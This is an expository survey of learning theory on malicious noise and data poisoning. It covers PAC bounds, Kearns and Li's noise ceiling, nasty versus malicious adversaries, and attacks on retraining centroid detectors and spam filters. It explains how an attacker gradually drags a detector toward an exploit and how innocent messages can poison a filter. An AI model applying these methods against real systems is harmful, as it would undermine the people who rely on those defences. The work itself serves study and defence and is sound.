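# Learning theory of malicious noise and bounds on poisoning tolerance

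## Learning from examples and detectors that retrain on their own traffic

A machine learning program learns its rules from examples, so anyone who supplies some of the examples can influence the rules. Data poisoning is the deliberate use of that influence. Two groups of researchers have tried to prove how much poisoning a program can withstand. Computational learning theorists took up the question in 1985, when Leslie Valiant, whose 1984 paper had done much to start the field, analyzed learning when an adversary can tamper with a share of the training data. Around 2006, computer security researchers took up the narrower problem of poisoning attacks on intrusion detectors that keep learning from the network traffic they monitor.

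### Learning a rule from examples

Valiant's model is called PAC learning, for "probably approximately correct". Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, introduces it with the example of a child and a picture book. An adult tells the child whether each picture shows a dog. After enough pages, the child can label most new pictures correctly without having been given a definition.

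In the formal version, a target rule labels every possible input yes or no. The learner knows only that this rule belongs to some class of rules. It receives inputs drawn independently from a probability distribution, which it does not know either, and each input comes with its correct label. After some number of examples, the learner must choose a rule of its own. The error of that rule is the probability that it disagrees with the target rule on a fresh input from the same distribution.

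The target error, ε, is the largest share of fresh inputs that the learned rule may get wrong. The confidence parameter, δ, is the largest allowed probability that the learner misses this target. The learner needs ε because learning a rule exactly could require seeing every rare case. It needs δ because a random sample may be too unrepresentative to yield even an approximately correct rule.

Suppose a mail filter records whether each message has an attachment, comes from an unknown sender, arrived at night, and contains a link. It stores the answers as four digits, so 1100 is a message with an attachment from an unknown sender, sent by day, without a link. Suppose also that the target rule is "block if there is an attachment and the sender is unknown". An algorithm that goes back to Valiant's 1984 paper starts with all eight possible conditions, such as "attachment" and "no attachment", and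 strikes out every condition that is false of some message marked "block". After seeing 1100, it strikes out four conditions and keeps attachment, unknown sender, day and no link. If 1111 comes next, it also strikes out day and no link, which leaves the target rule.

That was a lucky pair of messages. To see how many are enough in general, consider any rule whose error is above ε. The chance that it agrees with one random example is below 1 − ε, and the chance that it agrees with m of them is below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). If the class H holds |H| rules, the chance that any bad rule at all survives m examples is below |H| · e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives the sample size in Servedio's survey:

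m = (1/ε) · (ln |H| + ln(1/δ))

With v yes-or-no attributes, there are 3^v rules of the mail filter's kind, since a rule can require each attribute to be true, require it to be false, or ignore it. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives a sample size of 74 messages with four attributes and 140 with ten. Reducing δ to 0.005 raises the 140 only to 163, whereas reducing ε to 0.01 instead raises it to 1,399.

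The formula does not depend on the input distribution, so the guarantee is distribution-free, meaning it holds for any distribution. Fixed-distribution learning requires success on only one known distribution. In both cases, the learner is tested on the same distribution it trained on. Servedio contrasts this with an animal that has learned which plants are good to eat in the savannah and then finds itself in a rain forest.

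Many useful classes contain infinitely many rules, which makes ln |H| infinite. The VC dimension, d, roughly takes its place. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For example, rules of the form "accept every number between a and b" can label the numbers 1 and 2 in all four ways. With any three numbers, no such rule can accept the smallest and largest while rejecting the middle one, so d = 2. For rules that draw a straight line across a plane and accept one side, d = 3.

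*Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) points out that the basic model makes no allowance for noise in the data. In the mail filter, a single false label can do permanent damage. Suppose the training data includes one message 0100 (unknown sender, no attachment) with the false label "block". The algorithm removes "attachment" from its rule, which becomes "block every unknown sender". If all sixteen kinds of message are equally common, the error rises from zero to 25%. No number of correctly labeled messages will lower it, because the algorithm cannot restore a condition it has removed.

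The natural fix is to let the learner contradict some of its training examples. A minimum-disagreement learner picks the rule in the class that contradicts the fewest. Given a hundred honest messages and the one false one, the true rule contradicts one example and "block every unknown sender" contradicts about 25, so the learner picks the true rule. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li proved a more general result for Valiant's malicious noise, where each example has a probability η, the noise rate, of coming from an adversary who may put anything there. If η is below ε/4, where ε is the target error, any rule that comes close to the fewest disagreements on a large enough sample meets that target with high probability. Finding such a rule may take a lot of computing time, however, because it may require trying every rule in the class.

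In Kearns and Li's definition, the adversary corrupts the training examples, but the learner's error is still measured on clean inputs from the original distribution. The learner therefore doesn't have to predict what the adversary will send next.

### Detectors that move with their traffic

An anomaly detector learns what normal activity looks like and raises an alarm at anything too far from it. This is useful in computer security because the detector needs no examples of attacks, so it has at least a chance of catching new kinds of intrusion that experts' hand-written rules tend to miss.

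Normal activity changes, however. Network traffic varies with the time of day, and the sequence of requests that programs make to an operating system depends on which programs are running. A detector trained only once would raise more and more false alarms, so designers let detectors retrain, in the extreme case after every input.

Designers of detectors that retrain on their own traffic knew early on that an intruder could exploit the retraining. In the 1990s the research institute SRI built an intrusion detector, NIDES, which kept a statistical profile of each user on about fifty measures, such as processor time and files used. It updated the profiles daily and gave older data less weight. Anderson, Frivold and Valdes (1994), in *Next Generation Intrusion Detection Expert System (NIDES) Training Course*, told the system's prospective operators that an intruder could defeat the statistical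 approach by "slowly moving to a new norm". Their slides suggest possible remedies, including tests for trends and fixed prohibitions that learning cannot relax, but do not quantify how slowly the intruder would have to move, or for how long.

To get a figure, theorists needed a detector simple enough to analyse, and they settled on the centroid detector. Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, give its standard form. Each input becomes a point in space. The detector holds n stored points, computes their mean c, and accepts a new input x if

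‖x − c‖ ≤ r

that is, if x lies within a fixed radius r of the mean. This is crude, though less so than it looks. Estimating how common every kind of input is would take an enormous amount of data when each input has many attributes, and the detector only has to know whether x lies in a sparsely populated region. A standard mathematical device, the kernel, also lets the accepted region take complicated shapes. Researchers have used centroid detectors for intrusion detection, for wireless sensor networks and on the vibrations of jet engines.

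Retraining moves the mean. If the detector never forgets, then the i-th new point to pass the test changes the centre from c(i−1) to

c(i) = c(i−1) + (x(i) − c(i−1)) / (n + i)

and each newcomer counts for a little less than the one before. If the detector keeps a fixed window of n points, each newcomer pushes an old point out:

c(i) = c(i−1) + (x(i) − x(old)) / n

The designer can choose to remove the oldest point, a random point, or the point nearest to the new one. A fourth option, average-out, subtracts a copy of the current mean, so the detector needs to store only its centre. In all these versions, a point that fails the test has no effect on the detector. The radius also stays fixed. Operators usually set it by hand after looking at false alarms, and Kloft and Laskov remark that a radius that adjusted itself would give attackers a second thing to poison.

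Retraining only on accepted points stops an attacker from dragging the mean with a distant point. But the detector checks only that a point is near the current centre, not where it came from or what it is for. Suppose n = 100, r = 1, the centre is at 0, and the attacker has an exploit at distance 1.5, which the detector rejects. The attacker sends a harmless input at distance 1 in the same direction. The detector accepts it and, under average-out, moves its centre to 0.01. The boundary is now at 1.01, and the attacker can place the next harmless input there.

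The attacker can add to the training data but cannot change what is already stored, which Kloft and Laskov describe as having "append" permission but not "write" permission. For example, the owner of a web server can secure the machine but cannot easily stop strangers from sending it requests. Kloft and Laskov also assume that the attacker knows the algorithm and the current position of the centre. This assumption is pessimistic but reasonable, because security engineers do not usually rely on keeping a mechanism secret, and someone who can eavesdrop on the protected application gets much the same innocent traffic as the detector trains on.

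Spam filters that retrain on incoming mail have the same weakness. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) describes a hypothetical spammer who plans to send the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and first sends an innocent message, "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that processes words one at a time can't distinguish the two, so once it has learned to pass the innocent message, it also passes the pitch.

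Most of the same group had already classified such attacks in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006), by their influence, their specificity and the kind of security failure they cause. A causative attack alters the training, while an exploratory attack looks for mistakes the program already makes, without changing the training. A targeted attack concerns one input or a small set, while an indiscriminate attack aims for any success within a broad class. An integrity attack gets something harmful accepted. An availability attack causes so many errors that the system becomes useless, for instance by making a detector reject so much legitimate traffic that the administrator switches it off.

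Moving a centroid towards a chosen exploit is a causative, targeted integrity attack. Barreno and colleagues observed that continual retraining makes causative attacks easier, because the program's judgments are supposed to change over time and a gradual attack may be hard to tell from ordinary drift.

### A fraction and a count

In their 2006 paper, Barreno and colleagues discuss both questions that the theory tries to answer. The first is what fraction of the training examples can be bad before learning fails. On this they cite Kearns and Li, whose theory of learning against an adversary was the earliest they knew of. The second is how many bad points an attacker must send to shift a detector by a given distance, and they derive their own bound on that number for a centroid detector.

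The two theories define failure differently, so dividing the number of bad points by the total doesn't turn one question into the other. PAC learning measures average error. Suppose an attacker shifts a detector just far enough to admit one exploit, and the detector still judges 99.9% of honest traffic correctly. With ε at 1%, the detector meets the PAC standard even though the attack succeeds.

In the PAC model, the number of bad examples grows in proportion to the sample size. At a noise rate of 5%, a sample of a thousand contains about fifty bad examples and a sample of a million about fifty thousand, so a fraction is a more natural measure than a count. In the simplest model of a retraining detector, every new point comes from the attacker. The bad fraction of the incoming data is 100%, and no learner could learn anything from that data. Two things protect the detector: the n honest points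 it started with, and the acceptance test, which limits how far any one new point can pull it. It therefore makes sense to count the points the attacker needs and compare that number with n.

The answers also differ in scope. Kearns and Li's upper limit on the noise rate applies to every learning algorithm for nearly every class of rules, however much computing time the algorithm has. A bound on the effort needed to shift a centroid detector applies only to centroid detectors, and it depends on how the detector discards old points. Kloft and Laskov defend this narrower scope because they doubt that any analysis could be useful for all attacks in all circumstances. They also complain that the PAC results have no connection to the algorithms people were actually using. That complaint seems a little unfair, since a limit on every algorithm also applies to those in use, wherever the model fits.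 But the model does not always fit, as Barreno and colleagues noted in 2010. It does not fit the centroid detector, which learns without labels and retrains because its input distribution changes, whereas the PAC model assumes a fixed distribution.

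## What the adversary is allowed to change

A noise rate of 20% can mean that a clerk accidentally mislabels one example in five, or that someone who has read the whole training set rewrites whichever fifth will do the most harm. Learning theorists have a model for each case and several for the cases in between.

The mail filter can illustrate all of them. Each message is again four digits, for attachment, unknown sender, night and link, and the target rule blocks a message that has an attachment and comes from an unknown sender. Suppose the learner asks for ten examples, and the honest ones would be these:

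| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0010 | 1000 | 1100 | 0101 | 0011 | 1010 | 0000 | 0110 | 1001 | 1101 |
| pass | pass | block | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | block |

In several of the models, the adversary can tamper only with examples selected at random. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, describes this as tossing a biased coin for each example. The coin lands heads with probability η, the noise rate, and heads opens that example to tampering. Suppose η is 0.2 and the coin lands heads at messages 4 and 9.

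### Wrong labels on honest inputs

The mildest model, random classification noise, has no adversary. In *Learning From Noisy Examples*, Angluin and Laird (1988) illustrate it with a customs official who learns to recognize smugglers by searching every traveler. The official sometimes misses a smuggler's stash, or arrests an ordinary traveler because someone has hidden contraband in the luggage. In this model, each label is wrong with probability η, independently of everything else, so messages 4 and 9 both reach the learner with the label "block".

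The rate has to stay below one half. At exactly one half the labels carry no information, and above it they describe the opposite rule better than the true one. Below it, the noise does surprisingly little harm. Take a rule whose true error is e. It disagrees with a noisy example if the rule is wrong and the label is right, which has probability e(1 − η), or if the rule is right and the label is wrong, which has probability (1 − e)η. The sum is

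η + e(1 − 2η)

For the target rule e is zero, so its expected rate of disagreement is η, and every rule with some error has a higher one. The noise squeezes the rules closer together without changing their order. A minimum-disagreement learner can still find a good one, provided it has enough examples to tell them apart. In Diochnos's statement of Angluin and Laird's theorem, this many are enough:

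m = 2 / (ε²(1 − 2η)²) · ln(2|H|/δ)

If the learner doesn't know η, it can use an upper bound on it. For the filter with four attributes, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 4,491 messages at η = 0.2 and 40,417 at η = 0.4, compared with 74 when all labels are correct. Ten messages are far too few. In the noisy sample above, the true rule contradicts two examples, while "block if sent by day with a link" contradicts only one.

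Angluin and Laird thought their model suited cases where a reliable process selects the examples and a separate, fallible process labels them. It does not fit a noisy transmission line, which can garble the input as well as the label.

In malicious classification noise, an adversary chooses whether to flip the label each time the coin lands heads. In the sample, the adversary would do well to flip message 4 to "block" and leave message 9 as it is. The rule "block anything an unknown sender sends by day" then fits all ten examples, but the true rule doesn't.

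Diochnos shows that this is no harder than random noise for a minimum-disagreement learner, which can still cope with rates close to one half. The adversary can act only when the coin lands heads, which is equally likely for every kind of message. If a wrong rule differs from the target on a share e of all inputs, the adversary can make about eη of the labels favor the wrong rule, while about e(1 − η) still favor the target. The gap is e(1 − 2η), as before.

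The adversary gains much more from choosing which examples to corrupt. In nasty classification noise, it sees the whole sample and then flips the labels on any fraction η of the examples. Here it would flip messages 3 and 10, the only two that the filter ought to block, and the learner would receive ten messages all labeled "pass". In a larger case that Diochnos works through, the adversary picks a set of inputs whose share is slightly more than the target error ε and flips just over half of the labels there. Most labels on those inputs are now false, and a learner that minimizes disagreements follows the majority. If ε is 10%, corrupting slightly more than 5% of a large enough sample makes the learner miss its target.

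In agnostic noise, the adversary must commit before the sample is drawn. It chooses a false labeling that differs from the target on at most a share η of inputs, and the learner then gets random inputs with those labels. If all sixteen kinds of message are equally common, η = 0.2 lets the adversary mislabel three kinds. If it chose 1100, 1101 and 1110, it would happen to produce the same ten labels as the adversary who could see the sample.

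### Wrong inputs as well

Malicious noise is older than any of the label models above. In *Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions*, Valiant (1985) studied how to learn rules such as "block if A and B, or if C and D". He also asked how his algorithms could tolerate some errors in the examples, including errors that an adversary had chosen to do the most damage. His answer covered only low error rates, and Kearns and Li quote him as suggesting that "the learning phenomenon is only feasible with very low error rates".

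Kearns and Li assume the worst about errors, even though most are not deliberate. They argue that because the PAC model makes no assumption about how the inputs are distributed, it would be odd to rely on the errors having a convenient form. Their examples are a teacher who is occasionally wrong, unreliable communication equipment and hardware faults. Such faults may be rare, but they can corrupt the data unpredictably. The adversary was at first a way to cover every possible accident, and only later a model of an attacker. Kearns and Li also confirmed Valiant's suspicion by showing that no learner can withstand malicious noise at a rate of ε/(1 + ε), which is slightly below the target error. They took some comfort in finding that a learner can make up for errors of any kind if something else keeps them rare enough.

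At each step, the sampler draws an honest example and tosses the coin. On tails the learner gets the honest example, and on heads it gets whatever input and label the adversary chooses. The adversary has unlimited computing power. It knows the target rule, the input distribution, the examples so far and the learner's internal state, but not which examples will come next.

By message 4, the adversary has seen three messages, one of which, 1100, teaches the filter something the adversary doesn't want it to learn. The adversary replaces message 4 with a copy of 1100 labeled "pass". At message 9 it can't know that 1101 is about to arrive, so it sends 1100 labeled "pass" again. The learner ends up with one true and two false labels for 1100, and message 10 reaches the learner unchanged.

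The adversary destroyed two honest messages but could not choose which two, so the remaining eight are still a fair random sample. For this reason, theorists usually think of malicious noise as additive, meaning that the adversary adds bad examples to the good ones without removing any.

Under strong malicious noise, the adversary sees all ten honest examples and all ten coin tosses before it acts. It can still change only positions 4 and 9. But it now knows about message 10, so it can use one position to contradict 1100 and the other to contradict 1101.

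*PAC Learning with Nasty Noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 1999) removed the last restriction. Its adversary sees the whole honest sample, chooses a fraction η of the examples, and replaces them with arbitrary ones. (In the definition now common, the number of bad examples is random, as if set by coin tosses, but the adversary still chooses which ones they are.) The adversary can replace messages 3 and 10 with two copies of 1011, an attachment from a known sender, at night, with a link, each labeled "block". All ten examples then fit a rule that blocks only 1011 and so passes every message the filter should stop.

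The table gives the four messages that change in at least one of the models. The other six always arrive intact.

| Model | Who picks the examples | What the adversary sets | What it has seen | Messages 3, 4, 9 and 10 on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random classification noise | Chance | Nothing | No adversary | 1100 block, 0101 block, 1001 block, 1101 block |
| Malicious classification noise | Chance | Labels | Earlier examples | 1100 block, 0101 block, 1001 pass, 1101 block |
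| Agnostic noise | Adversary, in advance | Labels | Nothing | 1100 pass, 0101 pass, 1001 pass, 1101 pass |
| Nasty classification noise | Adversary | Labels | Whole sample | 1100 pass, 0101 pass, 1001 pass, 1101 pass |
| Malicious noise | Chance | Inputs and labels | Earlier examples | 1100 block, 1100 pass, 1100 pass, 1101 block |
| Strong malicious noise | Chance | Inputs and labels | Whole sample | 1100 block, 1100 pass, 1101 pass, 1101 block |
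| Nasty noise | Adversary | Inputs and labels | Whole sample | 1011 block, 0101 pass, 1001 pass, 1011 block |

These are only roughly in order of increasing power. An adversary that can flip any labels it chooses and one that can replace randomly chosen examples each have an ability the other lacks. Nasty noise is at least as hard for the learner as any of the others.

### Whether it helps to see the data first

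Unlike a malicious adversary, a nasty adversary knows the whole sample when it acts and can choose which examples to delete. Knowing the whole sample helps it less than one would expect.

In *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, Blanc and Gregory Valiant (2024) compared adversaries who see the sample with adversaries who must commit beforehand. A committed adversary replaces the honest distribution with a corrupted one, within the same budget, and the learner's examples are then drawn independently from the corrupted distribution. Blanc and Valiant proved that a learner that can withstand the committed adversary can also withstand the one who sees the sample, if the learner requests many more examples than it needs and uses only a random subset of them.

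An adversary who commits to a distribution before the sample is drawn cannot always imitate one who sees the sample first, so the proof cannot rely on such imitation. Blanc and Valiant give a small example. Suppose the honest data are fair coin tosses, written as 0s and 1s, and the adversary may change up to half of them. An adversary who sees the sample can turn it into all 0s or all 1s, whichever takes fewer changes. Over many runs, about half of the samples will be all 0s and the rest all 1s. No single distribution chosen in advance gives that result, because independent draws from a distribution that contains both digits will usually mix them within a sample.

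However, a random choice between two commitments, "always 0" and "always 1", gives exactly that result. If a random choice among commitments defeats the learner a third of the time, at least one of those commitments must defeat it at least that often. So it is enough to show that anything the informed adversary does looks to the learner like a random choice among commitments. The adversary has to corrupt the large sample without knowing which few examples the learner will use. Blanc and Valiant show that once the values of a modest number of examples are fixed, the examples in a small random group of the others are almost independent, as they would be under a commitment.

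If the original learner needs n examples, the new one has to ask for a number of the order of

n⁴ (ln k)² / γ⁴

where k is the number of things the adversary can turn one example into, and γ is how far the two success probabilities may differ. For yes-or-no labels k is only 2, so nasty classification noise is equivalent to agnostic noise however many kinds of input there are. The fourth power is expensive, though. For n = 100 it already comes to a hundred million, so this is a result about what is possible in principle, even if Blanc and Valiant do suggest that practitioners try subsampling.

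Some increase in sample size is unavoidable. Suppose the task is to estimate how many different items a distribution is spread evenly over, when there may be up to a million. Roughly a thousand draws, ignoring logarithmic factors, are enough against an adversary who commits in advance to what it will delete, but roughly a million are needed against one who sees the sample. In a thousand draws, most of the evidence comes from the few items that appear twice, and an adversary who sees the repeats can delete them. Blanc and Valiant also cite a later result showing that the equivalence can fail completely on infinite domains. For one task, a learner can succeed with finitely many examples against an adversary who commits in advance to the data it adds, but not against one who sees the sample first.

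For finite domains, then, a larger sample gives the learner nearly all the protection that hiding the training data from an attacker would. The learner must keep its random selection unpredictable until the attacker has finished. The same theorem covers malicious noise, which lies between the two extremes because the adversary sees only earlier examples. If the adversary also sees later examples, as in strong malicious noise, only the required sample size changes.

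### Whether it helps to delete examples

The remaining difference between the two models is the deletions. In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Guy Blanc, Yizhi Huang, Tal Malkin and Rocco Servedio ask whether these make learning harder when the learner's running time can grow only polynomially with the size of the problem. Without that limit the question is less interesting, because a learner that tries every rule can get its error down to a small multiple of η in both models.

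For distribution-free learning, they found that deletion hardly helps the adversary. Suppose a fast algorithm learns some class of rules to error ε under malicious noise at rate η, whatever the input distribution. Then a fast algorithm also exists for nasty noise at the same rate, with error at most

1.01 · (ε(1 − η) + η)

With ε at 5% and η at 1%, that is about 6%.

This is because deleting examples amounts to changing the input distribution. If an adversary removes every copy of 1101, the learner sees what it would have seen if nobody sent 1101. A distribution-free learner has to succeed on that distribution too, so its error on the remaining inputs is at most ε. It may be wrong about everything the adversary removed, but that is at most a fraction η of the inputs, which gives the extra term. Blanc and Valiant's theorem then accounts for a nasty adversary seeing the sample before choosing.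 *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) has since shown that in general the extra error cannot be made smaller.

Turning a learner that succeeds only some of the time into a reliable one was an unexpectedly difficult step in the proof. The normal method is to train on several separate batches and test the resulting rules on reserved data. This can fail against a nasty adversary, which sees all the batches and the reserved data together and can coordinate its changes, so the test is no longer independent of the rules being tested. The researchers had to find another way to combine the runs.

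If the learner only has to succeed on one known distribution, nasty noise can be much harder to tolerate than malicious noise. For any factor, say a thousand, there is a class of rules that a fast algorithm can learn to high accuracy under malicious noise at some rate η, but that no fast algorithm can learn to even 51% accuracy under nasty noise at a thousandth of that rate. The proof assumes, as cryptographers routinely do, that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but that no fast algorithm can reverse.

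The construction depends on what the learner can infer from contradictory examples. A target rule gives each input one label, so honest examples never contradict each other. If the learner receives 1100 with "block" and 1100 with "pass", it can infer that at least one of the two examples came from the adversary, but not which one.

In the constructed class, the inputs fall into two parts. The labels in one part repeat a long string of bits many times. The labels in the other part look random to anyone without a secret key, which depends on the string, so a fast learner has to recover the string. A malicious adversary can't remove the honest examples that show a bit is 1. It can only add false examples that show a 0, and the learner then treats the contradictory bit as a blank. The strings come from an error-correcting code that a fast algorithm can decode into a short list of candidates even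 when many bits are blank. The learner can then test each candidate on the other part.

A nasty adversary replaces the 1s with 0s, leaving no contradiction. Every string in the code has few enough 1s that the adversary can replace them all, so the learner sees only 0s, whatever the string was.

The gap can't arise this way in distribution-free learning, because the inputs might all come from the part with the secret key, and then no fast algorithm could learn the class even from honest data.

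The class is artificial, as the researchers acknowledge, and they leave open whether any natural class behaves like it. A learner also benefits from the gap only if it exploits contradictions, which many ordinary methods ignore. A minimum-disagreement learner ignores them because a contradictory pair adds exactly one disagreement to every rule's count, so the ranking stays the same. Methods that rely only on correlations between labels and features of the input also ignore them, because the two opposite labels cancel.

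For learners that ignore contradictory pairs, *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* gives a much smaller gap. If such a learner is fast and withstands malicious noise at rate η on a known distribution, then a fast learner exists that withstands nasty noise at any rate below η/2, with almost the same error. The malicious-noise sample above illustrates the factor of two. The adversary's first false copy of 1100 cancels the honest one, and its second leaves 1100 with a false label. The adversary therefore needs two bad examples to do what a nasty adversary does by relabeling message 3. If one-way functions exist, the factor of two is exact, because the guarantee fails for any fixed fraction of η above one half.

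### Senders and editors

Malicious noise is the natural model for an outsider who can only send traffic, and so can add training data but not change existing data. If the outsider sends 100 of the 1,000 messages that a filter trains on, η is 0.1. The outsider can usually see earlier messages but can't foresee what other people will send.

The malicious noise model differs from real attacks in at least two ways. It spreads the adversary's messages out by independent coin tosses, but a real attacker may send them all in one burst. Kearns and Li considered this problem for transmission faults, and noted that their results also hold when the adversary can alter a fixed fraction of the sample however it likes. More importantly, an outsider often controls the message but not its label, which may come from a user or an administrator. If that person labels everything correctly, the closer model is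 what Diochnos calls clean-label noise, in which the adversary chooses the input but the label must be correct. Malicious noise then overstates the danger, but a guarantee proved for it still holds.

Nasty noise describes an adversary who can edit the stored data, such as an employee with access to the training set or an intruder on the machine that holds it. Nasty classification noise describes an annotator who can read all the inputs but change only the labels. Diochnos would call both poisoning rather than noise, because the adversary selects its targets and works within a budget. Security researchers use "poisoning" more broadly, to include the outsider's false traffic.

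A designer with a guarantee against senders should therefore check how much of it still holds against editors. If the guarantee covers every input distribution, it also holds against editors at the same noise rate, but the error can grow by up to about η and the learner needs a much larger sample. If it covers one known distribution and the learner ignores contradictions, a tolerance of 4% against senders becomes just under 2% against editors. For other learners on a known distribution, there is no general guarantee.

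## The highest noise rate any learner can tolerate

Kearns and Li found that no learner can achieve a target error of ε when the malicious noise rate is ε/(1 + ε) or higher. For example, a filter allowed to get one message in ten wrong cannot tolerate a noise rate of one in eleven. The adversary needs no computing power or knowledge of how the filter learns, because it only has to make two different rules produce the same data.

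### Two rules and one set of data

Suppose a short rule blocks a message if it has an attachment and an unknown sender, and a long rule blocks it only if it also has a link. Both rules block 1101, but only the short rule blocks 1100, which has no link. Suppose also that only these two messages ever arrive, and that 90% of honest messages are 1101 and 10% are 1100. A filter that gets 1100 wrong then has an error of 10%. To do better, it has to identify which rule is true.

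Whenever the adversary gets a turn, it sends 1100 with the false label. Suppose the learner receives 1,000 honest messages and 100 from the adversary, in exactly the expected proportions:

| Message and label | If the short rule is true | If the long rule is true |
|---|---|---|
| 1101 block | 900 honest | 900 honest |
| 1100 block | 100 honest | 100 false |
| 1100 pass | 100 false | 100 honest |

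The learner sees only the totals, which are the same in both columns. The adversary supplied 100 of the 1,100 examples, or one in eleven.

In general, let the disputed input make up a share ε of honest traffic. It reaches the learner with its true label with probability (1 − η)ε, and with the false label with probability η. The two labels are equally common when

η = (1 − η)ε, so η = ε/(1 + ε)

For ε = 0.1, the bound ε/(1 + ε) is 0.1/1.1, or about 0.091. An adversary that controls more of the examples than it needs can make the extra ones honest.

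At this noise rate, no learning method helps. Let p be the probability that the learner ends up blocking 1100, taken over the random sample and any random choices the learner makes during training. Since the data look the same whichever rule is true, p is the same under both rules. The learner succeeds with probability at most p if the short rule is true and at most 1 − p if the long rule is true, and these can't both be above one half. So no learner can guarantee a 95% chance of success under both rules.

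The argument holds even if the learner has unlimited computing time and knows the noise rate, the mix of honest traffic and the adversary's plan. More data would not help, because they would only give more precise estimates of the same three proportions.

This way of proving that something can't be learned is called the method of induced distributions. One picks two or more possible targets and gives each an adversary, so that the corrupted data has the same distribution for all of them but no rule meets the target error for more than one. The single-supply version above follows Diochnos. The original proof by Kearns and Li is slightly longer because their learner can request messages that should be blocked separately from those that should pass, as was common at the time, and must meet the target error on each kind. They therefore needed four inputs, including a disputed one of each kind,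 but got the same formula. They also applied the method to learners that see only one kind of example, which can tolerate much less noise for many classes.

The single-supply proof requires only that the class contain two rules that agree on some input and disagree on another, which is true of almost any class that someone would want to learn. An exception is a class that consists of one rule and its exact opposite. Every honest example then counts against the wrong rule, and honest examples outnumber the adversary's at any noise rate below one half.

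The proof assumes the learner must achieve an error strictly below ε. If an error of exactly ε is acceptable, the adversary needs a disputed input with probability slightly above ε, so the result rules out every noise rate above ε/(1 + ε) but not that rate itself.

Random classification noise at a rate of one in eleven would have little effect on the same filter. Of 1,100 messages, 110 would be copies of the message 1100, about 100 with the right label and 10 with the wrong one. Even at a noise rate of 40%, about 66 would be labeled correctly and 44 incorrectly. The malicious adversary can put all its examples where honest ones are scarce, so 9% of the sample is enough to supply half of the labels there.

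Under malicious noise, a learner needs cleaner examples to become more accurate, whereas under random noise it needs only more of them. Reducing the target error from 10% to 1% lowers the highest malicious noise rate the learner can tolerate from 9.1% to 0.99%.

### How near a learner can come

Kearns and Li's guarantee for noise rates below ε/4 covers any rule that contradicts at most a fraction ε/2 of the sample. The proof compares the true rule with one that is too inaccurate.

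The true rule contradicts only examples from the adversary, so it contradicts less than ε/4 of the data on average. Now take a rule whose error is ε or more. An example can agree with it in two ways. Either the example is honest and the rule happens to be right about it, or the example comes from the adversary, who may have chosen it to support the rule. The probability of agreement is therefore at most

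(1 − η)(1 − ε) + η = 1 − ε(1 − η)

Since η is below one quarter, the bad rule agrees with at most 1 − 3ε/4 of the data on average, so it contradicts at least 3ε/4. The limit of ε/2 is halfway between ε/4 and 3ε/4.

It remains to make the sample large enough that chance doesn't carry a bad rule below the limit. By a standard bound on the number of heads in a series of coin tosses, one bad rule gets below it with probability at most e^(−εm/24), where m is the number of examples. Multiplying this by |H|, as in the basic PAC model, and setting the result equal to δ/2 gives

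m = (24/ε) · (ln |H| + ln(2/δ))

In this setting the learner draws m examples of messages to block and m of messages to pass, and the rule it picks has to stay within the limit on both samples.

A filter with twenty attributes has 3²⁰ possible conjunctions, about 3.5 billion. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 6,160 examples of each kind. In a sample of that size, on average, the true rule contradicts at most about 154 examples and a bad rule contradicts at least 462. The limit is 308. With honest data, the formula for the basic PAC model gives only 250 examples in all. The learner doesn't need to know the noise rate, since the limit depends only on ε.

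This guarantee covers noise rates up to 2.5%, and the ceiling is 9.1%. Most of that gap is an effect of the proof, which uses a wide margin to keep the sample small. With unlimited data, a minimum-disagreement learner can get as close to the ceiling as it likes. A rule with error e contradicts at least a share (1 − η)e of the data even if the adversary devotes every one of its examples to supporting that rule. The true rule contradicts at most a share η. If the learner prefers the other rule, then (1 − η)e is at most η, and so

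e ≤ η/(1 − η)

The right-hand side is the number of bad examples for each honest one, and setting it equal to ε gives the ceiling again. (A ratio of the same form limits how far an attacker can shift a centroid detector when it sends only part of the traffic.)

Near the ceiling, however, the learner needs far more data. Let Δ be the distance between the noise rate and the ceiling. A rule with error ε may then contradict a share of the data only (1 + ε)Δ larger than the true rule does, or about Δm more examples out of m. The number of contradicted examples varies randomly by about √(εm), so the difference clearly exceeds this variation only when m is well above ε/Δ².

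Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved that no learner can avoid this cost. In *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, which preceded their journal article of 1999, they showed that any learner needs a number of examples of the order of

ε/Δ² + d/Δ

where d is the VC dimension of the class. A rough way to see where the second term comes from is to let the adversary spend all its examples on one input and create a tie there. The learner may then be wrong about that whole input, which uses up nearly all of its permitted error. It has to learn everything else to an error of about Δ, and learning to an error of Δ takes about d/Δ examples even when the data are honest.

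Conjunctions over twenty attributes have a VC dimension of 20. With ε = 0.1, and leaving out constant factors, the terms come to:

| Distance below the ceiling (Δ) | Noise rate | ε/Δ² | d/Δ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.1% | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| 0.001 | 9.0% | 100,000 | 20,000 | 120,000 |

Because the constants are missing, only the ratio between the sample sizes is meaningful. Tolerating 9.0% noise instead of 8.1% takes forty times as many examples. The money needed to collect them would probably be better spent on checking where the examples come from.

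Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues also showed that, close to the ceiling, the minimum-disagreement rule needs at least on the order of dε/Δ² examples for some input distributions. For Δ = 0.001, that is two million rather than 120,000. They found another algorithm that needs only about as many examples as their lower limit, ignoring logarithmic factors. They proved this for one family of classes, where there are d possible inputs and any subset of them may be the target.

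### Tossing a coin on the disputed message

So far, the trained filter has had to treat every copy of 1100 the same way. Suppose instead that it classifies each copy by a coin toss. It then gets half of them wrong, whichever rule is true, so its error is 5% instead of 10%.

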